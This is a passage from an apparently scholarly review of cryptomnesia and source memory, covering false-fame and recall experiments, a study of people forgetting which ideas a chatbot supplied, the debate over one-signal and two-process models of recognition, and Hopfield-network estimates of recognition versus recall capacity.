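In the generate-new task, the participant tries to think of another four-legged animal. "Badger" comes to mind without any memory of her neighbour saying it or any feeling that it is old, and because she is trying to invent new examples, she takes it for one. In the fame test, the experimenter supplies a name that feels familiar to the participant. She remembers nothing about where she met it, so she attributes the familiarity to fame, as the test invites her to do. The recall-own error lies between these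 two. Someone who claims her neighbour's "trombone" knows that it is an old example and is wrong only about who said it.

If this is right, people should copy less when they check more. Elliman describes experiments by Marsh, Joshua Landau and Jason Hicks in which participants copied fewer old ideas when told to watch carefully for them, and more when under time pressure. So participants could have identified at least some of the copied ideas as old. C. Neil Macrae, Galen Bodenhausen and Guglielmo Calvini reached a compatible result in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* (1999), where people's tendency to take others' responses for their own depended on distraction, on how similar the sources were, and on the setting in which they tried to remember.

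The framework also predicts that improving someone else's idea should leave traces similar to those of having it, because the two involve much the same thinking. Elliman reports that people later claimed as their own 8.8% of the ideas they had improved, against 3.3% of those they had only imagined and 3.1% of those they had only met again. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, tested whether an improved idea might feel like one's own because it had become personally relevant. They asked some participants to improve ideas for their own use and others to improve them for an older adult. Improvement doubled later copying in the recall-own task in both groups. It had no effect on the generate-new task, which makes sense if working on an idea makes a person surer that it is old but less sure whose it was.

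Marsh and Bower proposed a simpler theory that uses only the strength of a memory, with two thresholds. People call an idea new if its strength is below both thresholds, credit it to somebody else if it is between them, and call it their own if it is above both. This explains both kinds of copying with a single quantity, and experiments have confirmed some of its predictions, such as that people are more likely to copy other people's ideas that are stronger in memory. But strength alone does not easily explain the experiments on improvement, where what people had done with an idea mattered, not only that they had met it again. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of this research, concludes that source monitoring is the most plausible account.

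Marsh and Bower's theory is still useful for thinking about machines, because it describes quite well how a system with only a single graded signal would behave.

### Forgetting which ideas came from a chatbot

People now produce many of their ideas while using a chatbot, a situation fairly similar to Brown and Murphy's group. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people later remember which parts of the work they did and which the chatbot did. Their 184 participants each received eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and entered five short ideas for each. They thought of the ideas themselves for half of the problems and copied them from a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, for the other half. They then wrote a sentence explaining each idea, again alone half of the time and with the chatbot's text the other half.

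About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether the idea was their own and whether the wording was, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first.

They remembered having worked on 87% of their sentences. Source memory was worse, and it depended heavily on how the work had been divided. The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates for each combination.

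| Idea came from | Sentence came from | Named the idea's source correctly | Named the sentence's source correctly | Confidence about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% | 85 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 79% | 80 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80% | 80 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% | 79 |

In the second row, guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time, but participants who had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea usually claimed the idea as their own too. We would expect this from the experiments on improvement, because explaining an idea in one's own words is a kind of work on it, and a week later the memory of that work looks like the memory of having had the idea.

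Writing style may explain part of this. The test showed participants the sentence without the original idea, so they had to judge the idea's source from the wording, and 58% said that style had sometimes helped them decide. Anyone who reasoned "this sounds like me, so it was my idea" would do very well in the first row and badly in the second without remembering anything about the idea. The 92% therefore probably overstates their memory, and the 38% probably understates it.

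But they did remember something about who had the idea. For sentences they had written themselves, they credited the chatbot with the idea 38% of the time when the idea was the chatbot's and 8% of the time when it wasn't. For sentences the chatbot had written, the figures were 79% and 36%. If they had gone by style alone, they would have given the same answer whoever had the idea.

Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model meant to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that when people recognised an item, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the wording 62% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, tending to credit themselves with the ideas and the chatbot with the wording. These figures are rough averages, because the model treats all items of a kind as alike and failed to capture how answers varied together from item to item.

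Participants were about as confident of the idea's source in the second row, where they were mostly wrong, as in the last, where they were mostly right. Within the second row, they were if anything slightly more confident when wrong.

Familiarity also led to errors on the unseen sentences. Participants correctly rejected 82% of those about problems they had never worked on, but only 61% of those about problems they had worked on. The sentences about familiar problems were meant to be easy to spot, and each contained an invented name, as in a proposal to deploy "AquaClean" kelp against microplastics. Knowing the problem apparently made even an outlandish solution seem familiar.

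The experiment compared working with a chatbot only with working alone, so it does not show that chatbots are worse in this respect than human partners. People in Brown and Murphy's groups also lost track of their sources, though no machine was involved.

Deciding whether one produced something or received it from outside is a special case of source monitoring called *reality monitoring*. (A teacher who asks a chatbot whether it wrote a student's essay wants a judgement of this kind from the machine.)

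### Whether a language model can have cryptomnesia

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an original poem and it reproduces, word for word, a little-known poem from its training data without naming the poet. This looks like a machine's version of "The Frost King", which did not credit Margaret Canby. Language models do sometimes reproduce passages exactly, so the comparison holds for the copying.

Cryptomnesia also requires a false belief about the copy. Macrae and colleagues define it as an illusion in which people wrongly believe they have produced a new idea. If Harrison had known where the tune came from, the notes would have been the same, but his copying would have been ordinary plagiarism. Only the false belief distinguishes the two, and it is not obvious what in a language model could correspond to it.

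The usual tests of memorisation don't tell a model to avoid copying, so a model that continues a passage word for word has broken no instruction and is doing what training prepared it for. Brown and Murphy's participants had to avoid what others had said, so their copying counted as an error. A comparable test of a model would ask it for something new, check the result against the training data, and then ask the model whether the result was original.

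A chatbot that has copied an obscure poem from its training data might call the poem original because its later training as an assistant has made that the usual reply. If it gives the same answer after reciting a nursery rhyme, we can learn nothing about the poem from its answer. The answer would be closer to a belief if the chatbot acknowledged reciting well-known verse and correctly called new verse original, but also called the obscure poem original. One could then reasonably say that the model had a way of monitoring its sources and that this monitoring had failed. That would be enough for a functional version of cryptomnesia, whatever one thinks about machine consciousness. Without such a pattern, "unattributed copying" describes what happened and assumes less.

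Such monitoring may be difficult for a model. The most obvious signal it could use is log-likelihood, but a chatbot picks tokens it finds probable, so nearly everything it writes has a fairly high log-likelihood. Memorised text tends to score higher still, but so do clichés. A model that went only by how unsurprising the poem was would be like Marsh and Bower's imagined participant, who has one number to go on and must set a threshold somewhere.

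False fame is easier to imagine in a language model than mistaking a borrowed idea for an original one, because it requires no belief about one's own originality. All it takes is a signal that something is familiar, a question that suggests a reason for the familiarity, and no record of the earlier encounter to correct the error. A model that has seen a scientist's name a few times in training, and lists papers she never wrote when asked about her, may be making a mistake similar to that of people who judged Sebastian Weisdorf famous because they had read his name the day before.

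## The dispute over whether recognition has two parts

Jacoby's equations for $R$ and $F$ assume that recollection and familiarity are two different things. William James described the difference from experience in 1890. He sees a painting on a friend's wall and is sure he has seen it before, but he can't tell when or how. Then he suddenly remembers that it is a copy of part of a Fra Angelico in Florence. Few psychologists doubt that people have both experiences. They disagree about whether remembering where he saw the painting draws on a different kind of memory from finding it familiar, or only on more of the same kind. Much of the argument has been about the shape of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve in recognition tests.

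### From confidence ratings to a curve

A woman studies 100 words and then takes a test with those words and 100 new ones. If she calls 78 of the studied words "old", her *hit rate* is 78%. That means little until we know her *false-alarm rate*, the share of new words she called old. Even both rates together can mislead, because someone with fewer hits and fewer false alarms may have a worse memory or may just be more cautious about answering "old".

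Researchers get round this by asking for confidence ratings, usually on a scale of six or more steps from "sure it's new" to "sure it's old". They first count only the "sure it's old" answers as "old" and calculate the hit and false alarm rates, which might be 48% and 5%. Then they include the next most confident answers, which might give 69% and 20%. Continuing down a six-step scale gives five such pairs. Plotting hits against false alarms gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). The area under the curve, or *AUC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen old word gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect memory.

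### One signal and a cut-off

*Signal detection theory* offers a simple account of such a curve. Every word has some familiarity, whether or not it was on the list, and the familiarity of new words follows a bell curve. Studying a word adds to its familiarity. If it adds the same amount to each word, the old words form a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"). The woman picks a level of familiarity, the *criterion*, and calls any word above it old.

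Let $c$ be the position of the criterion, measured from the point halfway between the two averages, so that a positive $c$ means she is cautious about saying "old". Let $\Phi(x)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. She says "old" to a share $\Phi(d'/2-c)$ of the old words and $\Phi(-d'/2-c)$ of the new ones. With $d'=1$ and $c=0$, that is 69% hits and 31% false alarms. Moving $c$ up or down traces out the whole curve of hits against false alarms, and a confidence scale works like several criteria used at once.

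A curve that arises in this way is symmetrical about the diagonal from top left to bottom right. People's curves usually bulge upwards on the left, because people get more hits at the highest confidence than this theory allows. Researchers measure the asymmetry by converting both rates into standard deviations, which turns the curve into a nearly straight line. The line's slope is 1 if the curve is symmetrical and less than 1 if it bulges on the left. Yonelinas (1994), in *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory*, reviewed earlier experiments and found many slopes near 0.8. In some of those experiments, longer study greatly improved performance without changing the slope.

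### Yonelinas's two-part model

Yonelinas proposed that the bulge comes from recollection. When the woman remembers that a word was the first on the list, she is sure that she studied it, however cautious she is being. New words almost never produce such a memory. So if $R$ is the chance that she recollects an old word, and she judges the rest by familiarity alone,

$$P(\text{"old"}\mid\text{old}) = R + (1-R)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right),$$

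$$P(\text{"old"}\mid\text{new}) = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right).$$

The first equation is Jacoby's formula for the inclusion test, except that his single number $F$ now depends on the criterion.

With $R=0.3$, $d'=1$ and $c=0$, the woman recollects 30 of the 100 old words. Of the other 70, 69% (about 48) are familiar enough to pass her criterion. Her hit rate is 78%, and her false-alarm rate is 31%. If brain damage removed recollection but left familiarity intact, her hit rate would fall to 69%, her false-alarm rate would stay at 31%, and the AUC would drop from 0.83 to 0.76. She would still recognise words far better than chance, and she might not look very impaired on an old-or-new test.

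A source test would reveal the loss. Suppose a man read half of the words aloud to her and a woman read the rest, and she must say which voice read each old word. If she remembers the voice for every word she recollects and for no others, she is right about the 30 words she recollects and guesses on the other 70, which makes 65% correct. With $R=0$ she guesses on every word and is right 50% of the time, even though she can still tell the old words from new ones.

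To test the model, Yonelinas had people study two lists of words and then asked whether each word came from one particular list. He estimated recollection by process dissociation and used the estimate to predict the shape of the ROC curve. When he lengthened the lists from 10 words to 30, estimated recollection fell from 0.56 to 0.40, while familiarity stayed at 0.50. The model predicted slopes of 0.64 for short lists and 0.76 for long ones, and the actual slopes were 0.57 and 0.74. The curve for familiarity alone was close to symmetrical, with slopes of 0.93 and 1.00. No participant gave a new word the highest rating.

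This result supports the model, which predicted whole curves from a few overall rates. But the experiment had only six participants, including Yonelinas himself, and each completed six sessions. His second experiment found the same pattern with four of the same people and two new ones.

### One uneven signal

The main rival keeps a single signal and drops the assumption that studying adds the same amount to every word. People attend more to some words than to others, so the old words may end up more spread out than the new ones. In this *unequal-variance model*, new words have an average strength of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and old words have a higher average $\mu$ and a larger standard deviation $\sigma$. If the criterion sits at strength $k$,

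$$P(\text{"old"}\mid\text{old}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-k}{\sigma}\right),\qquad P(\text{"old"}\mid\text{new}) = \Phi(-k).$$

The slope is then $1/\sigma$, so a slope of 0.8 means the strengths of old words are 1.25 times as spread out as those of new words. The bulge on the left comes from the old words that happened to get an unusually large boost.

Both models describe memory with two numbers, and they can produce almost the same curve. The table compares the woman in the example ($R=0.3$, $d'=1$) with someone who has no separate recollection, only one uneven signal ($\mu=1.55$, $\sigma=1.3$).

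| False alarms | Hits with recollection and familiarity | Hits with one uneven signal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 58% |
| 20% | 69% | 71% |
| 30% | 78% | 78% |
| 50% | 89% | 88% |

In this range the two models' hit rates never differ by more than two percentage points. They differ clearly only when false alarms are very rare (at 1%, the hit rates are about 36% and 28%), and experiments usually collect few answers there. Yonelinas, Aly and colleagues (2010), who defend the two-part model in *Recollection and Familiarity*, write that it rarely misses a measured point by more than one or two per cent. A rival that fits about as closely will be very hard to reject using these curves. Ashby (2024) says this similarity has made it difficult to tell the two kinds of model apart by experiment, and proposes new predictions that nobody had yet tested.

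The two models explain the bulge differently. According to Dobbins (2023) in *Recognition Receiver Operating Characteristic Asymmetry*, old items provide noisier evidence in the unequal-variance model, while they carry more useful information in the dual-process model.

In their review chapter *Recognition Memory*, Yonelinas and colleagues raise two objections to the noisy version. The first is theoretical: if old words vary more than new ones, a person with a lax enough criterion should call new words "old" more often than they do old words, which makes no sense. The equations do imply this, but it hardly matters in practice, because with the numbers in the table it would happen only to someone who accepted all but about one new word in eight million.

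Their other objection is more serious. If uneven study causes the extra spread, making study more uneven should increase it, but several experiments designed to make study more uneven found no evidence of an increase. Defenders of the unequal-variance model argue that one of these experiments, published in 2010, contained errors in its analysis and that its design, which mixed weakly and strongly studied words, did not test the idea. The single-signal account therefore lacks a confirmed explanation for the extra spread, but this doesn't show that the account is wrong.

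### Remembering and knowing

In 1985 Tulving introduced the *remember/know* test, in which people report which kind of memory they have. A person who recognises an item says "remember" if she recalls something about the occasion and "know" if the item is familiar without any such detail. Researchers can take the share of "remember" answers as an estimate of $R$. The share of "know" answers understates familiarity, because people are told to say "remember" when an item is both recollected and familiar, so researchers correct it by dividing by $1-R$.

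*Consciousness, Control, and Confidence* (Yonelinas, 2001) compared these reports with process dissociation and ROC curves. Under standard conditions, all three methods gave almost identical estimates. Again, dividing people's attention harmed recollection more than familiarity. A longer review, *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, 2002), covered thirty years of experiments and the dual-process theories built to explain why some changes harm one kind of recognition and mostly spare the other. For example, people who must answer very fast do especially badly at saying which items went together, but recognition of single items fades sooner over short delays.

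Dunn (2004), in *Remember-Know*, argued that a single memory signal can explain the reports without a separate process of recollection. On his account, a person compares an item's strength with two criteria. She says "know" when it passes only the lower one and "remember" when it also passes the higher one, so "remember" means "I'm very sure".

At first sight, this seems to conflict with experiments in which a manipulation changes the "remember" rate and not the "know" rate. It doesn't, and an example shows why. Put the lower criterion at strength 1 and the higher at 2, and let the strengths of old words have a standard deviation of 1. If their average strength is 2, people say "remember" to 50% of them and "know" to 34%. Now weaken every memory so that the average is 1. "Remember" falls to 16%, but "know" is still 34%, because as many words drop into the band between the criteria as drop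 out of it. A single signal has produced what looks like damage to one process only. (Dividing by $1-R$ reveals part of the trick, since the estimate of familiarity then falls from 68% to 41%.)

In *Remember-Know*, Dunn used a database of 72 studies with 400 conditions to examine five arguments that remember/know results rule out a single signal. Dunn concluded that each argument was flawed and that signal detection theory was consistent with the existing data. The results therefore don't rule out a single signal, but they also don't establish that there is only one, because the two-part model could accommodate much of the same data.

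The close agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence for two parts than it seems. An ROC estimate of $R$ and a "remember" rate may both pick out the items at the top of a single scale of memory strength. Process dissociation is harder to explain this way, because a participant has to say which list a word came from, and she can't tell that from a strong feeling alone.

Pratte and Rouder (2012) ran three experiments with manipulations chosen to separate recollection from familiarity as much as possible. They also built a version of Yonelinas's model that did not require averaging over people or words. Their estimates of recollection and familiarity rose and fell together across conditions and experiments, so they concluded that a single process driving both was the simpler explanation. This is probably the strongest evidence for a single signal in this literature, although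 two processes that both benefit from good study would also tend to rise together.

### Tests that ask for the source

The two models' predictions differ more clearly when everything on the test is old. In 1997 Yonelinas had people study pairs of words, then tell the original pairs from pairs made by shuffling the same words. All the words were familiar, so familiarity should have been of little use and people should have relied mostly on recollection. Recollection either brings something back or doesn't, so under the dual-process model the ROC curve should be much closer to a straight line. Under the unequal-variance model it should be curved on any test. The observed curves were close to straight. By 2010, Yonelinas and colleagues counted well over 50 published experiments that had repeated the pattern, including tests of which voice had spoken a word and where on a screen it had appeared.

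A test with two guesses gives a similar result. People see four items, choose the one they studied, and then make a second choice in case they were wrong. If each item has a graded familiarity, second choices should be better than chance even when the first was wrong. In a test of single items, second choices did improve along with first ones. In a test of word pairs, however, second choices were close to chance, apparently because people who failed to recollect the right pair had almost no other information to guide them.

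Critics pointed out that the curves from source tests often still bend a little, though they should be straight if only recollection is at work and it has a threshold. The reply in *Recollection and Familiarity* is that familiarity can also help identify a source, for example when one source is more familiar than the other. When people heard one list five days before the other, the curve for telling them apart was strongly bent, presumably because they credited the more familiar words to the recent list. Familiarity would not have helped if the lists had been equally strong, and the same is true of Huppert and Piercy's patients, who judged between yesterday's pictures and today's.

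People can also fuse an item with its source. Someone who has to remember that the word "elephant" appeared on a red background may imagine an elephant red from sunburn. The word and its color then form a single image, which can be familiar as a whole.

This reply could easily become an excuse, since a defender can attribute any bend in a curve to familiarity after the fact. Two findings count against this. Researchers have produced the bend deliberately by separating the lists in time or encouraging people to fuse the items. Amnesic patients who had lost recollection but kept familiarity did badly on ordinary word pairs but much better on pairs they had learned as invented compounds, such as "cloud-lawn" for a yard used for sky-gazing.

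Still, source ROCs sometimes depart from the straight line, which is awkward for the model. When people studied 200 photographs of very similar suburban houses and then had to recall which side of the screen each had appeared on, their ROC was much more curved than source tests usually give. Yonelinas and colleagues call this a boundary condition. They concede that they could not have predicted it from their model, which doesn't describe how the brain represents anything, but they did expect it from a more detailed model of the hippocampus and surrounding cortex.

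### Patients with one kind of memory damaged

If amnesia removes recollection and leaves familiarity, patients' ROC curves should be symmetrical. In 1998 Yonelinas and colleagues found symmetrical curves in amnesic patients with extensive damage to the medial temporal lobes, the region that includes the hippocampus, while healthy people's curves bulged on the left as usual. Because weak memory alone might produce a symmetrical curve in anybody, the researchers also cut the study time of healthy participants until they did no better than the patients. Their curves still bulged. Other laboratories have repeated the basic finding several times.

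One exception leaves the objection open. In 2006, severely impaired patients who had produced symmetrical curves took another test with only 10 words to study, and their curves became slightly lopsided. Yonelinas and colleagues suggest that patients can hold on to two or three words from such a short list and recollect them. Supporters of the one-signal view can reply that the short list strengthened the patients' memories, which brought back the usual curve for stronger memories. The control group with short study times favours the two-part account, but a few words on a short list are weak evidence for either explanation.

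The reverse case is rarer. A patient described in 2007 had damage next to the hippocampus but not to the hippocampus itself. Her remember/know answers suggested that she had lost familiarity and kept recollection, and her ROC curve was flattened, as the two-part model predicts for someone who relies on recollection. A one-signal theory has no obvious explanation for these results, but they come from only one patient, so the evidence is limited.

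Researchers also disagree about where in the brain each process happens. Yonelinas and colleagues assign recollection to the hippocampus and familiarity to the cortex around it. Others, including Wixted and Squire (2010) in *The role of the human hippocampus in familiarity-based and recollection-based recognition memory*, dispute how far the processes divide between these areas. This question is separate from how many processes there are, because someone could accept two and think that both need the hippocampus.

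### Recollection that comes in degrees

By the mid-2000s, critics of Yonelinas were no longer simply arguing that recognition is one process. Wixted and Stretch (2004), in *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments*, pointed out that people could judge on a single scale and still draw on more than one source of evidence. A person might add up what she recollects and how familiar an item feels, then compare the total with her criterion.

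John Wixted developed the idea in *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007). He accepted that both leading models describe ROC curves accurately, but judged that the studies comparing them directly almost unanimously favored signal detection. In his view, hardly any decision rests on recollection or familiarity alone, so sorting answers into one category or the other will not separate the two processes.

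Wixted and his colleagues also denied that recollection has a threshold. *Recollection Is a Continuous Process*, a 2009 paper by Laura Mickes and others, describes a test. If recollection either happens or fails, people should be very accurate when they are highly confident and at chance otherwise. If it comes in degrees, accuracy should rise step by step with confidence. The paper favours the second view. In 2010 Wixted and Mickes set out a full model in which recollection and familiarity are both graded. Cha and Dobbins, in *Critical tests of the continuous dual-process model of recognition*, note that this model assumes people give the two kinds of evidence equal weight, whereas most dual-process theories give recollection more.

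Yonelinas and colleagues replied in 2010 that critics had misunderstood what a threshold is. The model allows a person to recollect a lot or a little about an event. It requires only that for some items she recollects nothing useful, not even faintly. The misunderstanding was natural because the 1994 paper had called recollection "all-or-none", meaning that a person either retrieves something about the event or retrieves nothing.

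Once both sides have said this, they differ fairly little. Onyper et al. (2010) proposed a model in which recollection fails for some studied items and varies in strength for the rest. In two experiments with words and travel scenes, it fitted the overall results better than either standard model. People may also differ in how they recognize items. Another 2010 study, described in *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, fitted the models to individuals and concluded that some relied only on graded evidence while others also used recollection that either succeeds or fails.

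### A strong sense of oldness and no source

The threshold matters less to whether people can recognise something without remembering its source than whether memory provides more than one kind of evidence. If people have a single signal, "familiarity without recollection" is just a name for weak memory. Someone who finds a word vaguely familiar but can't place it has a weaker form of the same signal as someone who remembers it fully, and she should remember the source too if that signal becomes strong enough.

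If there are two signals, her familiarity with the words can be arbitrarily strong even when she remembers nothing about their source. With $d'=3$, $R=0$ and $c=0$ in Yonelinas's equations, she recognises 93% of the old words and wrongly accepts only 7% of the new ones, far better than the woman with $R=0.3$ and $d'=1$. Yet she names the right voice 50% of the time, while the other woman does so 65% of the time.

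Ingram, Mickes and Wixted (2012), in *Recollection Can Be Weak and Familiarity Can Be Strong*, came close to finding this in people with normal memories. Participants gave "remember" or "know" answers, rated their confidence, and were tested on their memory for sources. Confident "know" answers were more often correct than hesitant ones about whether the word was old, but no more often correct about the source. For "remember" answers, accuracy on both questions rose with confidence. The procedure explains part of this difference, since people say "know" when no details come to mind. But if one signal supplied everything, it is hard to see why stronger "know" answers would bring no gain in source memory.

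The result carries extra weight because it comes from researchers who had spent years defending signal detection against Yonelinas. They still hold that the signals are graded, but they now propose two of them. Together with the findings on amnesic patients and word pairs, this makes two kinds of evidence the more likely account of human recognition, although Pratte and Rouder's experiments are a strong reason not to consider the question settled.

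The same comparison can be made outside psychology, such as with the strength of a signal inside a language model. High accuracy on old-or-new judgements doesn't show whether a system has kept the source or never had it. The informative experiment is to strengthen memory for the item, by repetition or longer study, and test whether accuracy about the source also rises or stays at chance.

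## Neural networks that recognise more than they can recall

A researcher sets every connection in a small artificial network and can calculate what can be recovered from them, whereas nobody can inspect a person's memory to check whether it ever held the source of a fact. One of the simplest such networks is the *Hopfield network*, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It can recognise far more patterns than it can reproduce, although it stores them all in the same connections.

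### Storing patterns in connections

A Hopfield network has $N$ units, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and a connection between every pair. A pattern is one setting of all the units, like a black-and-white picture with one unit per dot. Storing a pattern strengthens the connection between any two units that agree in it and weakens the connection between any two that differ. If $\xi_i^\mu$ is the value of unit $i$ in pattern $\mu$, then after $P$ patterns the connection between units $i$ and $j$ is

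$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\xi_i^\mu\,\xi_j^\mu .$$

Every pattern changes every connection, much as every training document adjusts the same weights in a language model.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy. Each unit in turn adds up the values of the other units, weighted by its connections to them, and switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. When the network stores few patterns, the units settle into the original. *Model of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex* (Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier, 2001) puts the limit at $0.145N$ patterns for a network of $N$ units, beyond which recall collapses.

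Recognition needs only one number. The *energy* of a pattern $x$ is

$$E(x)=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}x_i\,x_j\,w_{ij},$$

which is low when the pattern fits the connections. Bogacz and colleagues asked how well this number separates old patterns from new ones.

### How many patterns the network can recognise

Take a stored pattern, $\xi^1$, and put the formula for the connections into the formula for the energy:

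$$E(\xi^1)=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\xi_i^1\,\xi_j^1\,\xi_i^\mu\,\xi_j^\mu .$$

When $\mu=1$, each term is a product of squares and equals 1. There are $N(N-1)$ of these terms, so together they contribute about $-N/2$, which is the signal.

The other $P-1$ patterns contribute noise. If the patterns are random and unrelated, each of their terms is as likely to be +1 as −1. Every pair of units appears twice in the sum, so there are about $N^2P/2$ separate terms, and their sum has a standard deviation of $N\sqrt{P/2}$. Doubling this to count each pair twice, then dividing by $2N$, gives the noise a standard deviation of $\sqrt{P/2}$.

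A new random pattern has the same noise and no signal. The energies of old and new patterns therefore form two bell curves of equal width, centred on $-N/2$ and 0. This is the plain signal-detection model of the previous section, with $d'=N/\sqrt{2P}$. The best criterion is halfway, at $-N/4$, and the error rate is 1% when that distance is 2.33 standard deviations:

$$\frac{N}{4}=2.33\sqrt{\frac{P}{2}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P\approx 0.023N^2 .$$

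A network of 1,000 units can thus tell about 23,000 stored patterns from new ones with 99% accuracy, but it can recall only about 145. Doubling the number of units doubles the patterns it can recall and quadruples those it can recognise. Simulations by Bogacz and colleagues agreed closely with the formula.

Recall fails much earlier than recognition because it needs nearly every unit to be right, and each wrong unit adds to the noise on the others. When the network has 999 units of a stored pattern, they push the missing unit towards its correct value with a strength of 1, against noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{P/N}$. With 23,000 patterns stored, the noise is about 4.8, so the missing unit comes out right only 58% of the time. Recognition still works because the energy combines the slight advantage of all 1,000 units into one reliable total. The table extends the same arithmetic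 to other numbers of patterns.

| Patterns stored (1,000 units) | Old and new patterns told apart correctly | One missing unit filled in correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | almost 100% | 99.6% |
| 23,000 | 99% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 87% | 54% |
| 500,000 | 69% | 52% |

Recognition gets gradually worse as the network stores more patterns, with no sharp limit. At 500,000 patterns, the network does as well as a person with a $d'$ of 1.

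*Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (2007) attributes the gap to the amount of information each task requires. Familiarity needs only one bit per pattern (old or new), while recall has to produce the whole pattern. Recognition does not use the connections more efficiently, though, since recalling 145 patterns of 1,000 units returns about 145,000 binary values, while recognising 23,000 patterns returns at most 23,000.

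### Adding a source to the pattern

Bogacz and colleagues did not model memory for sources, but their network can easily include it. Suppose one of the 1,000 units records which of two lists a pattern came from, +1 for list A and −1 for list B. Recalling the source then means filling in that unit's missing value. After 23,000 patterns, the network would recognise 99% of the old ones and identify the right list for 58% of them, when guessing would give 50%. This gap would arise in an undamaged network with a single store for items and sources.

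Storing one of the patterns ten times, always from list A, makes the push on the source unit ten times as strong, and the network identifies the right list 98% of the time. If five of the ten presentations come from list A and five from list B, their effects on the source unit cancel, so the pattern is extremely familiar but accuracy about its source returns to 50%. If no unit records the source, accuracy stays at 50% however often the pattern is stored.

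Strengthening an item can improve source memory in a system with only one kind of memory, provided the system stored the source with the item and the source was the same each time. The network does not retain the order of the patterns, because its connections are sums, and the order of addition does not change a sum.

### Where the calculation stops applying

The figure of $0.023N^2$ assumes random, unrelated patterns, but real experiences and texts resemble one another. Bogacz and colleagues stored 15 patterns that each shared 10 of their 50 values with another pattern, A, which they left out. The network then classified A as old in 62.4% of 1,000 runs. With only three related patterns, it wouldn't have made this mistake. People make the same kind of error after hearing a list such as "sugar", "sour" and "taste", when they often claim to have heard "sweet".

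The other limitation is that the Hopfield network doesn't recognise anything by itself. Bogacz and colleagues say that an "external agency" sets the units to the test pattern and calculates the energy. They therefore designed a network whose neurons do the calculation. One layer represents the stimulus, each neuron in the next layer roughly classifies it as old or new, and a final neuron outputs the majority classification. This version uses information from only half of the neurons at a time, so its capacity is half as large, at $0.012N^2$.

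They based the model on recordings from the perirhinal cortex, an area beside the hippocampus, in monkeys. About a quarter of the neurons there respond strongly to a new object and only weakly or briefly when it reappears. If the human perirhinal cortex worked like the model, it could tell about 100 million familiar patterns from new ones with one error in a million. That estimate counts only the roughly 4 million neurons of the kind the model imitates. They estimated that CA3, a part of the hippocampus with about 2.3 million neurons, could recall about 100,000 patterns. Both figures depend heavily on the models behind them, but the gap is large enough to suggest why a brain might have a separate system for recognition, which needs far fewer neurons per pattern than recall.

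### Why the brain might need a slow learner and a fast one

Random patterns have nothing in common, so a network that stores them has no general knowledge to acquire. People also need to learn what robins, herons and eagles share. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) argues that this kind of learning conflicts with the rapid storage of single events. The paper illustrates this with a network David Rumelhart devised. The network's input is a concept and a relation, such as "robin can", and training adjusts its connections until it gives all the right completions, here "grow", "move" and "fly".

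Training presents each proposition many times, mixed with the others, and changes the connections only slightly each time. Changes that help with many propositions accumulate, while those that help with only one tend to cancel out. McClelland and colleagues call this *interleaved learning*. When they repeated the simulation with 500 passes through the propositions, the network came to represent similar living things by similar internal patterns. The method depends on small steps because learning a new fact all at once would take large changes to the connections that store everything else.

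Their solution is two systems. The cortex learns slowly, and its representations overlap. The hippocampus learns fast and represents each event with a small set of active neurons that other events hardly use. It later reactivates the events, partly during sleep, so the cortex learns from one experience in many small steps. Animal experiments support a gradual transfer to the cortex. In two studies, rats that lost the hippocampal system within a day of learning performed at chance. Rats that lost it later did much better, which implies that the memory no longer depended on the hippocampus.

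The theory also explains how people can remember a fact but forget its source. McClelland and colleagues imagine someone who watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon on television, during a party for a grandfather's seventieth birthday. If the hippocampus repeatedly reactivates Armstrong's words in different settings, the cortex learns the words but keeps no reliable memory of any one setting. If the reactivated memories include the party, the cortex can gradually learn that too. The cortex therefore learns whatever recurs, including a source, as the Hopfield network does when the same source accompanies a pattern ten times.

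### Similar and dissimilar lures

*Modeling Hippocampal and Neocortical Contributions to Recognition Memory* (Norman and O'Reilly, 2003) simulates the hippocampus and the neocortex and gives each simulation recognition tests. The cortical network has an input layer for an item's features and a layer of 1,920 hidden units, about 192 of which respond strongly to any one item. Learning strengthens the links from an item's features to the hidden units that respond to it most, and those units then suppress the others. A new item therefore weakly activates many hidden units, while a familiar item strongly activates a few. Norman and O'Reilly call this change *sharpening* and measure familiarity by the average activity of the 192 most active units. The network can use this measure to recognise items, but it can't recall anything.

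Their hippocampal network represents each item with a small set of linked units that overlaps little with the sets for other items. A partial cue activates some of the set, and the links activate the rest. The recall score for a test item is the number of features the network retrieves correctly, minus the number it retrieves wrongly, divided by 24, the number of features in an item.

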